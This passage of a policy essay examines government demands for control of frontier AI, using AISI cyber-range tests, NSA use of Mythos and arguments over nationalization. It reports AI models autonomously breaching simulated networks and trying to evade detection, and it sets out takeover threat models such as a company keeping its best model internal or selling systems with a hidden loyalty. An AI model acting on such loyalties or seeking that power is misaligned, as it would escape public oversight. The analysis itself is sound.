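# Government demands for control of frontier AI, and the danger of one party holding it

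## What would a government be asking for, and what is an AI "super weapon"?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few private companies build most of them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. The same model that writes software for a bank can also look for security holes in a foreign network. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense, or Pentagon) fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use. Since then officials and commentators have argued about the broader question of whether a state should control the models themselves. A working frontier model depends on several separate things, and a state that obtained only one of them might gain little.

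### From data to a working model

A model starts as a program that describes a large mathematical network with a great many adjustable numbers, which are random at first. During training, computers feed the network pieces of text, code or images, compare its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Tens of thousands of specialised chips may repeat this for weeks or months. The resulting numbers are the weights, which Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes as the trained parameters that encode what the model has learned. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser and refuse some requests. The weights encode these refusals along with the model's knowledge, so nobody can switch the refusals off like a setting.

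To run the finished model, computers load the weights into the chips' memory and calculate an answer one fragment of a word at a time. The more people use the model, the more chips this takes. Most customers of a leading model send requests over a network to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and never hold the weights themselves. Other software on those machines screens the traffic.

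There is no settled recipe for any of this. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to describe experiments that succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and disappointing training runs that need long analysis. Much of what the staff know about this has never been written down.

So a government could make at least five different demands. It could ask for the training code and research secrets: the programs, the data, the tests and the findings about what works. It could ask for the weights. It could ask for use without restrictions, so that the developer drops the limits that its contract or its training places on the model. It could ask for compute, meaning the chips and data centres. And it could want the staff, who are the hardest to requisition. A state can install a new board and a new chief executive, jhallard points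 out, but it cannot make a researcher stay, or try hard. (This may change. If AI takes over most of the research work, a company that once depended on 200 irreplaceable people might depend on 15 executives, and governments have long practice in handling executives.)

### A ministry with one piece of the system

Suppose a ministry receives only the weights of a leading model, and there are a trillion of them at one byte each. The file is one terabyte and fits on an ordinary consumer disk. But to run the model at a useful speed, the ministry must hold the whole file in chip memory. With 288-gigabyte chips, it needs at least four (1,000 ÷ 288 ≈ 3.5) for a single copy, not counting working space, and one copy serves a limited number of people. An intelligence service that wants to run thousands of copies in parallel needs a data centre. The ministry also lacks the program that controls how the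 chips combine the weights, and the software the model uses to browse, write files or run code. Competent engineers could probably rebuild much of this software, since developers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) publish similar programs.

Adapting the model is harder but feasible. Engineers with the weights and some compute can train the model further on their own examples, which is how the ministry would try to remove refusals it dislikes. Without the developer's data and tests, the ministry would struggle to tell what else the training had damaged.

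Weights alone are not enough to update a model, because the next generation comes from a new training run, which takes code, data, a great deal of compute and people who know how to combine them. jhallard therefore argues that forcing a company to hand over an existing model would give the state a depreciating asset. The model would fall behind competing closed models within a quarter, and within a year perhaps behind what capable hobbyists can run at home. These figures come from a thought experiment, not measurement, and jhallard concedes that an older, hardened system is good enough for some military purposes.

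A ministry that controlled only the data centre would have machines but no frontier model. It could download open weights, such as those that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and run them on a large scale, but it would learn nothing from the chips about how another company trained its best system. It could only adapt and update what is already public. Compute is, however, easier to transfer than code and research secrets. A rival company would know at once how to use extra chips, as jhallard notes, whereas a competitor's research tricks may not fit its own designs. Existing data centres could change hands within weeks, while new chip orders take months or years. A state might therefore seize compute less for its own use than to hand it to a more willing company.

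If the ministry has only unrestricted use, it needs no data centre, and its model stays current if the contract covers new releases. But it depends on the developer and the cloud company, either of which can cut off the service or run short of capacity. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House worried in spring 2026 that Anthropic did not have enough compute to serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. A contract also doesn't change the model's weights. In jhallard's scenario, the military wins its terms and then finds that the model still refuses to sort intercepted messages. Only the developer can retrain the model or let the customer do so.

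Even "unrestricted" use has legal limits. The Pentagon's formula was "any lawful use", under which the vendor may not forbid anything the law allows. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten piece with anonymous contributors, argues that the law forbids less than the public assumes. On its reading, US agencies may not set out to collect Americans' data in bulk, but they may keep what they obtain "incidentally" and then search it for particular people, and the Department of War can change many of the relevant rules itself.

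### Use, custody and ownership

People tend to use the word "nationalization" without distinguishing between use, custody and ownership. Use is permission to send requests to a model and act on the answers. Custody is possession of the weights, which lets the holder copy the model, alter it and keep running it after the developer objects. Ownership is title to a company or its assets, with the power to appoint the people who make the decisions.

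A state can have any one of these without the others. An agency that has access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through a contract has use. If the agency held a copy of the weights on its own machines, it would have custody, though Anthropic's shareholders would still own the company. The US government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel gives it part-ownership but no custody of any model. Custody is the hardest of the three to reverse. A developer can cancel an account, and a later government can sell shares, but Just Security observes that nobody can withdraw weights that have been openly released. A copy held by a ministry is more contained, but the developer still could not recall it without the ministry's help.

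### The ladder of state control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a range of government controls, and says the US will probably escalate in stages. The first stage is visibility, in which the state learns what companies are building because developers report accidents, disclose their computing clusters and submit models for testing. The next is conditional permission, in which the state gains a say over who may use a model, under what monitoring, and whether the weights may leave the company. In spring 2026, for example, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* described this as the start of government regulation of deployment, "sort of".

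Operational integration reaches into the work itself: classified development, secure facilities, government direction of chips and power, and a company that comes to depend on defence contracts. Ownership, or "hard nationalization", stands at the top. The Cairo Review expects it to become a serious option only if the lower rungs fail to satisfy the government or a crisis strikes. Four things could push Washington upwards:

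- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger
- a major advance that officials learn of too late
- armed forces that cannot do without the models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The order of the rungs is a forecast, and events in the United States have not followed it. Claude was already in use on classified systems when the executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary early government access to new models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and treats the order as part of a broader shift of access decisions out of open politics and into national security. The rungs are perhaps better read as kinds of control that a state can combine than as steps it must take in order.

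Soft nationalization is any arrangement in which the state gains control of a company through rules, contracts and pressure, short of taking ownership. Full nationalization transfers ownership to the state. The Cairo Review describes the soft form as "already underway" in the United States and the full form as an option for a crisis, partly because a takeover would raise questions of compensation, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

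In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the government should neither nationalize AI companies nor take stakes in them, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. By October, he was vowing to use executive tools against companies that would not work with the government, in an interview with The Information (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). These positions are consistent because the government can have leverage over a company without owning shares in it.

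Others do want government ownership. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, hope that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of profit. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* and would pay the present owners nothing.

### "Super weapon" as a claim

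Much of the pressure behind these demands comes from a belief that frontier models are becoming so capable that a single general system could give its holder power in cyber operations, warfare, intelligence and scientific research that nobody else can match. One name for such a system is a "super weapon", a term with no agreed legal or technical definition. Unlike a missile, which does one job, the same system could break into networks, read intercepts, plan military campaigns and design new missiles.

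The influential March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) used "superweapon" more narrowly, for weapons that advanced AI might help a state build. It distinguished two grades of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, for example through sensors that reveal every submarine or a missile shield that stops any counterstrike. The paper defined superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and called it "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Alexandr Wang, a co-author who now runs AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that coming models could dramatically speed up research in weapons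 and biology, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A related term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that its holder can keep indefinitely and turn into lasting global power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term and collects statements of the idea, including a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that such an advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

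During the Anthropic dispute, commentators began to describe the AI itself as the weapon. The analyst Ben Thompson, in a passage that Gruber (2026) reprinted, argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have had every incentive to destroy it. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith wrote about a coming "superweapon", though he worried mostly that members of the public might use AI agents to make a virus. Torenberg (2026), in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay on a venture capital firm's site, wrote of "superweapon proliferation" and imagined a fast-food and weapons corporation selling President Truman an atomic bomb with a kill switch. Ackerman, from the opposite end of politics, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

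These writers do not all mean the same thing, and the strongest version of the claim holds only if several conditions are met. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation to give a decisive military advantage. If AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did, the leading country would not necessarily gain such an advantage, and a single state is unlikely to develop the technology while its rivals stand by. Subnuclear dominance requires less, so evidence for it would not establish a strategic monopoly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison because the same chips are used for video games and medical imaging. The Cairo Review partly sides with him, arguing that the more AI executives describe their products as near-weapons, the stronger they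 make the case for state control.

Two fears lie behind the claim, and both stem from exclusive access. One is that a company will hold such power outside public control. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a small lead might make this possible. The top companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. The leader could then keep its best model for internal use and develop weapons that threaten the US military, or sell the government systems with a hidden loyalty to the company. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, also thinks that a company with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. Both arguments depend on advances that may not happen, and Cotra's also requires them to happen quickly.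 Some company leaders share at least part of the worry. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants government, rather than any one company, to control the tools and make the decisions.

The other fear is that the state will take the power for itself. If a system moves from a company to a government, one party still has exclusive access to it, and that party already has the police and the army. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain "an unshakable totalitarian regime". One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalization was more likely, with the executive branch deciding which models are released and what values developers train into them.

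## Is frontier AI already a weapon that matters to states?

Both fears assume that a frontier model gives its holder real power over others. For most kinds of power, there is little public evidence either way. Hacking is the exception, because a British government body has tested successive models on it since 2023, and an American intelligence agency has reportedly used one of them. Hacking is therefore the best area in which to test the assumption, though a model's success at it would be little evidence that models matter for submarines or missile defence.

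### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also gives models puzzles that each test one skill. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

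In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or later version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, luck alone would produce a gap this wide in the newer checkpoint's favour nearly one time in five, even if the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, are better evidence of progress. The April version got stuck on the ordinary IT sections and never finished the range, while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

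AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. Both spring models exceeded that trend. But only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the suite can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

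The test networks had no security staff defending them, Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given it network access. AISI therefore concluded from the April results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own.

It then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a firm with valuable research. Its network has three separate domains, single sign-on, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Nobody planted a weakness for the models to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest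 cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's July model, never solved it. The models had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator, and AISI gave them only that goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford.

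The Zero Energy simulation still differed greatly from an attack on a defence ministry's network. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, and there was no human or AI security team to respond to the intrusion. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal servers from the start. This meant they began from what AISI described to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, as "a position of assumed compromise".

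The test also omits some weaknesses of real networks, which are full of old equipment and careless users. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. Haigh's assessment seems about right. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but he does not take the test as proof that they can reliably beat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

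The lack of a security team is probably the omission that matters most to a government. A military network worth attacking has people watching it, and an intruder they notice may lose both its access and its methods. The testing firm Irregular measured something close to this in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its success at evading detection barely rose, from 51% to 52%. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

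Real attackers are succeeding with less than the most advanced AI. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, relays the agency's account of recent AI-driven incidents. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with common tools, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply than before, often using open models. Google's analysts found a case in which an AI system turned a new software patch into a working attack within hours, with no human involved. They also found a China-linked espionage group building its own automated attack tool, according to an Odia-language report by the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). AI hacking already matters to states, at least as victims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

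### What the developers claim

OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical, the top level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, a model was Critical if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

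Some of the evidence is public. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model turns known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious ones that had become known more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. These results came from a special access setting, and the ordinary product does not offer the same capabilities.

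OpenAI classified its own model, and Irregular's findings fit awkwardly with that classification, since no fully hardened target was compromised in Irregular's tests. The two may have used different targets, or OpenAI may have preferred to err on the side of caution. A developer also has mixed motives, because a frightening label is good advertising but gives the company a reason to keep its best product from paying customers and gives officials a reason to want control of it.

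Nearly all the public evidence on whether AI can help with chemical and biological weapons comes from its developers. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check this fairly fine distinction because the details of such tests would be dangerous to publish. The distinction also matters less to state power than it might seem. A contagious agent would spread beyond the enemy's borders, so a capable state gains less from one than a small group that wants to do harm does.

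### The National Security Agency and Mythos

Governments' use of the models is another kind of evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks for the United States. It is part of the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. In April 2026 Axios reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview anyway, though Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Indian Express' *US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

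In June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it adapt Mythos for offensive cyber operations (summarised in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*). A person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether anyone had used it in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment. Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

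*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (New York Times, 2026) reports that by August, current and former officials were describing critical tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. A recently departed senior official said that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". NSA officials also argued that finding and patching holes in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Mythos.

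These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, some of whom presumably wanted to keep the model, and none describes a successful operation. Still, an agency that fights to keep a supplier its own department has banned probably finds the product useful, though that doesn't mean it needs this particular one. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, is building systems that can swap one model for another, whoever made it, which suggests it doesn't consider any single model a super weapon. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said operators might even want an open Chinese model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

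CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said it would not be misplaced to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Nothing public about the NSA's work supports a comparison that strong. The reported uses are espionage, sabotage and defence, all of which the agency did before it had Mythos.

### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

The argument for a decisive advantage, which Cotra applied to companies, depends on AI speeding up AI research, the leader pulling away as a result, and that lead becoming military power before anyone catches up. The argument can hold even if today's models are not decisive.

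How far a leader can pull ahead depends on how much AI speeds up research. If the leader is three months ahead when its AI begins to make research ten times as fast, it will make 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace before the runner-up reaches the same point. If research only doubles in speed, it will make six months' worth. In either case, the runner-up's research then speeds up too, and it follows the same path three months behind. The leader therefore has only three months to use its advantage, however large, unless it can sabotage its rival or the rival lacks the compute to follow.

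There are signs that AI development is starting to speed up. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete alone, and AISI calculates from METR's results that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Astra models also formed hypotheses and ran experiments in Zero Energy, which looks a good deal like research. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development. On that evidence, a three-month lead currently amounts to less than six months of ordinary progress, and nowhere near thirty. Faster programming may not help much while researchers still wait weeks for training runs and compete for the same chips. But this is one company's finding about itself, and the acceleration could still come.

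No developer has yet pulled well ahead of the others. The leading developers score close together on the capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research institute, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. Haigh, drawing on AISI's reporting, puts them four to six months behind and expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills sometime in 2027. According to the New York Times article, American experts estimate that China is six months or less behind in models, though probably years behind in making advanced chips.

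Leads in frontier AI shrink partly because rivals can copy better models. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one to gain some of its ability without access to its weights. In a memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

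These figures may understate how dangerous the lead is. They cover models that outsiders can test, so they would miss a company's best system if it were kept for internal use. A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in what a model can do. The OpenAI model from July failed Zero Energy every time, but the one from November, four months later, never failed. Epoch's open-weight lag is about that long. China's shortage of chips is perhaps the best reason to think a lead could grow, because if AI does the research, whoever has more chips can run more AI researchers.

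The last step, from capability to military power, has the least evidence behind it. The Pentagon can adopt software quickly. One official said it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But it still flies aircraft designed in the 1950s, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, has stressed that it has historically under-deployed AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). A commentary in The Cipher Brief argues that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side's armed forces are better at using what they have.

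Most military power also requires things that software cannot supply. A model might design a better missile in an afternoon, but its owner would still have to test the missile, build several hundred and train crews to fire them. That takes years, and the leader in the example above has only three months. Military power also requires electricity for data centres, factories for drones and people to occupy territory. The United States does not control all of these inputs. The New York Times (2025) reported that the Pentagon and the AI companies both badly need Chinese batteries. An AI lead could eventually speed up factories, but only after someone has built the machines for the AI to run.

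Cyberattack is the obvious way to avoid the need for factories. During the Biden administration, the Chinese hacking campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids. The breaches were serious, but the United States kept its government and armed forces. An AI-run campaign could be much larger and faster, and a sudden attack that disabled a whole country's infrastructure would amount to what Hendrycks and colleagues called subnuclear dominance. No public test has come close to showing that a model could do this. An attacker facing a nuclear power would also have to stop missiles and submarines whose controls aren't connected to the internet.

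A state with Mythos or Astra can probably break into more networks, more cheaply, than it could without them, and find more of the security flaws in its own. That is enough reason for a defence ministry to quarrel with its supplier. Nobody has yet shown that such a model would let one state overpower another. The argument that a future model will do so depends mostly on a research speed-up that Anthropic has looked for in its own work and not yet found.

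## Should the state or private companies control it?

People already disagree about who should control AI models, because a model can matter to a state long before it could overpower one. They disagree about who can use a model, who owns it, and who sets the limits on its use. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon could already use Claude and didn't ask for shares, but it wanted to set the limits. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

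Confusing these questions makes people look inconsistent when they aren't. A person can want laws that limit what every developer and agency does with AI and still object when one department tries to remove a limit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen remarked that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who had spent years calling for more oversight of AI developers, faced the same charge of hypocrisy when he opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

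Owning a company doesn't determine who sets the limits either. In October 2026 President Trump announced that taxpayers would receive a 40% stake in a new shipyard run by the defence company Anduril. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, looked for the terms but could not find out whether the stake gives the public any say in what the company does.

### The state's monopoly on force

Noah Smith argues for state control in Noahpinion, claiming that a state can make laws and keep order only if no private group can defeat it. Americans may own guns, but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. One nuclear bomb would not defeat the US armed forces, but they couldn't stop its owner from destroying a city. AI executives expect their models to become at least that powerful, so Smith thinks a company that insists on full control of its models is asking to own nuclear weapons. If several companies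 succeed, he expects a few "god-warlords" to rule and governments to survive as relics. Smith calls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a friend, and he dislikes how the administration behaved. But he thinks the company can only submit or try to overthrow the state, and he recommends that it submit.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson makes the democratic argument that voters elect the Congress that passes the laws and the president who commands the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. He also quotes Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who makes the practical argument that words like "autonomous" and "defensive" have no fixed meaning, so whoever interprets them in a contract ends up making military policy.

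Thompson also argues that international law binds only those whom someone stronger can force to obey. The United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. If AI protects its holder in the same way, he says, a company that has it and claims independence is building a rival to the state, and the state will either subdue the company or destroy it.

The democratic argument is sound, but it doesn't require the government to control the company. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House whom Smith quotes, agrees that private firms probably shouldn't write policy limits into military contracts. Yet two administrations accepted those limits, and Ball thinks the Pentagon should cancel a contract it regrets and say why. A supplier that declines to sell a service isn't commanding the army, particularly when a competitor is willing to sell it. OpenAI reached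 its own agreement with the Pentagon the same week.

Military buyers complain that the maker of a hosted AI model keeps control of it and can change it without telling them, which a missile manufacturer can't do after delivery. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that would make the model less useful to anyone developing a rival frontier model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon backed down and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model instead. Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, took the episode as proof that Anthropic was able and willing to alter its models in secret to suit its own policies, as its critics in government had feared.

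The safeguard had nothing to do with military work, but a commander who depends on a hosted model can't easily detect such a change. That is a good reason to want custody of the weights, or at least the right to inspect and freeze the version in use, but a much weaker reason to want to own Anthropic.

The argument from power depends on AI capabilities that don't exist yet, and Thompson grants that current models obviously don't rival the US military. Smith's version also proves less than he claims, because a monopoly on force has never required the state to own the weapons makers. The state only needs to be able to stop a company from using its product as a weapon. Private companies build American bombers and missiles under secrecy rules and export controls, which looks a lot like the third option that Smith says doesn't exist.

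The state may already have the power to stop an AI company. In a comment thread on Noahpinion, one reader argued that if Amodei tried to become a dictator, the military could cut the power lines to his data centres. The reply was that an AI agent that will crash cars or blow up a gas plant on command is still a weapon. That is a fair point about customers, who could do harm before anyone intervened, but the reader is probably right about the company, because data centres are large, easy to find and use a lot of electricity. The military would have a harder time if copies of the model were running elsewhere, or if its own systems relied on the model.

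Torenberg, who writes for Andreessen's investment firm a16z, tests the same intuition with a story about a corporation that owns the atomic bomb. It is mid-1945, with an invasion of Japan ahead, and the company has two bombs ready. It offers President Truman either a public demonstration in an uninhabited place or a bomb that disarms itself over population centres. The company keeps its own arsenal and can turn the kill switch off. Most readers will feel that no president could accept this. Torenberg says that the answer isn't obvious and that the US government won't always be the best steward of a new invention, but he wants its critics to name a better one.

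The story favours the government more than the facts of the Anthropic dispute do. Truman has only one supplier, while the Pentagon had several. The corporation forbids the main use the president has in mind, whereas Anthropic refused only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and said that, as far as it knew, neither exception had slowed military adoption. It is also not obvious that buying a bomb that would not explode over a city would have been the wrong choice.

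### A Manhattan Project for AI?

Calls for a government takeover are older than the Anthropic dispute. Minto (2026) reports in *Le intelligenze artificiali saranno nazionalizzate?* that the AI entrepreneur Charles Jennings argued in Politico in 2023 that only nationalization could control systems so fast and intelligent that their behaviour becomes dangerously unpredictable. Supporters often cite the atomic bomb, which was developed by the Manhattan Project, a military programme. The precedent is less military than it sounds, because control of the bomb passed in 1947 to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency.

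Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a repeat in *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay. He wrote that sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed. He presented this mainly as a forecast of what would happen whether or not people wanted it. As of December 2026, no such project is publicly known, and Anthropic has recently moved the other way by listing its shares on the stock market. The period Aschenbrenner named has only just begun, so it is too early to call him wrong.

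He argued partly from the risk of theft. If research secrets and weights decide which country leads, he said, they deserve the same protection as the designs of the newest bombers and submarines. The comparison weakens the case for a takeover, because private contractors design and build those bombers and submarines. State custody doesn't guarantee secrecy either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project. Guards also can't stop distillation, because copying a model's abilities this way requires only its answers. A government can do some things a company can't, such as tracking foreign spies, but it can do them for a company without owning it.

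The bomb is a reasonable guide to controlling who builds the next frontier model, but a poor one to controlling who runs a model that already exists. States kept control of the bomb partly because it needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large and conspicuous plants to produce. The nearest counterpart in AI is the advanced chip. Few companies can make these chips, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. But running a single copy of the trillion-weight model described earlier would take about four, and ordinary businesses buy the same chips for their own purposes.

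AI and nuclear weapons differ most in how easily they can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. This makes weights more important to guard than a blueprint, and it makes a state monopoly harder to keep. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a government that seized every American lab would have exclusive access to today's capabilities for roughly that long, unless it could also suppress open models, including China's.

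A bomb also has one purpose, whereas a general model has thousands. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel prefers to compare AI to industrialization, according to notes on his *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He says free societies responded to industrialization by regulating particular uses that could serve as weapons, not by giving governments a right to requisition factories. Similarly, every missile factory depends on electricity, but a government can keep a missile secret without owning the power stations, because the secrets lie in the last few steps of production. On this view, armed forces could buy general models like anyone else and keep only their own data, plans and military software secret.

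A weakness of the comparison with electricity is that electricity doesn't plan the operation. If a general model could do most of the work of an attack by itself, few secret steps would be left to protect, and the model would start to resemble a bomb. There is some evidence of this for hacking. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the Astra models received only a goal and worked out the rest.

Finally, nuclear weapons have no civilian value, so the public lost nothing when private ownership was banned. Smith himself points out that the public may own cars, which can kill a crowd, because restricting them as tightly as guns would devastate the economy. A general ban on private AI might do the same. Futurism cites an analysis by the St. Louis Federal Reserve in which AI-related spending accounted for around 38% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Some economists dispute that figure, and it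 measures what companies spent on AI, not what anyone gained from using it. But even nuclear policy came to separate weapons from civilian technology. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, while the government kept ownership of the weapons.

The Manhattan Project had no existing industry to take over. A government that wanted to copy it now would find OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (the owner of the AI developer xAI), whose combined valuation was approaching $4 trillion in June 2026, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), as well as Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. *AI #195*, a November issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese Qwen series. To gain exclusive control, the government would have to absorb several rivals at once, each with its own code and methods, because if it took only one, the others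 would carry on.

So the nuclear analogy supports closely monitoring large chip clusters and strongly protecting model weights, but it gives much less support to a state monopoly on making or using AI.

### Public ownership, from the left and the right

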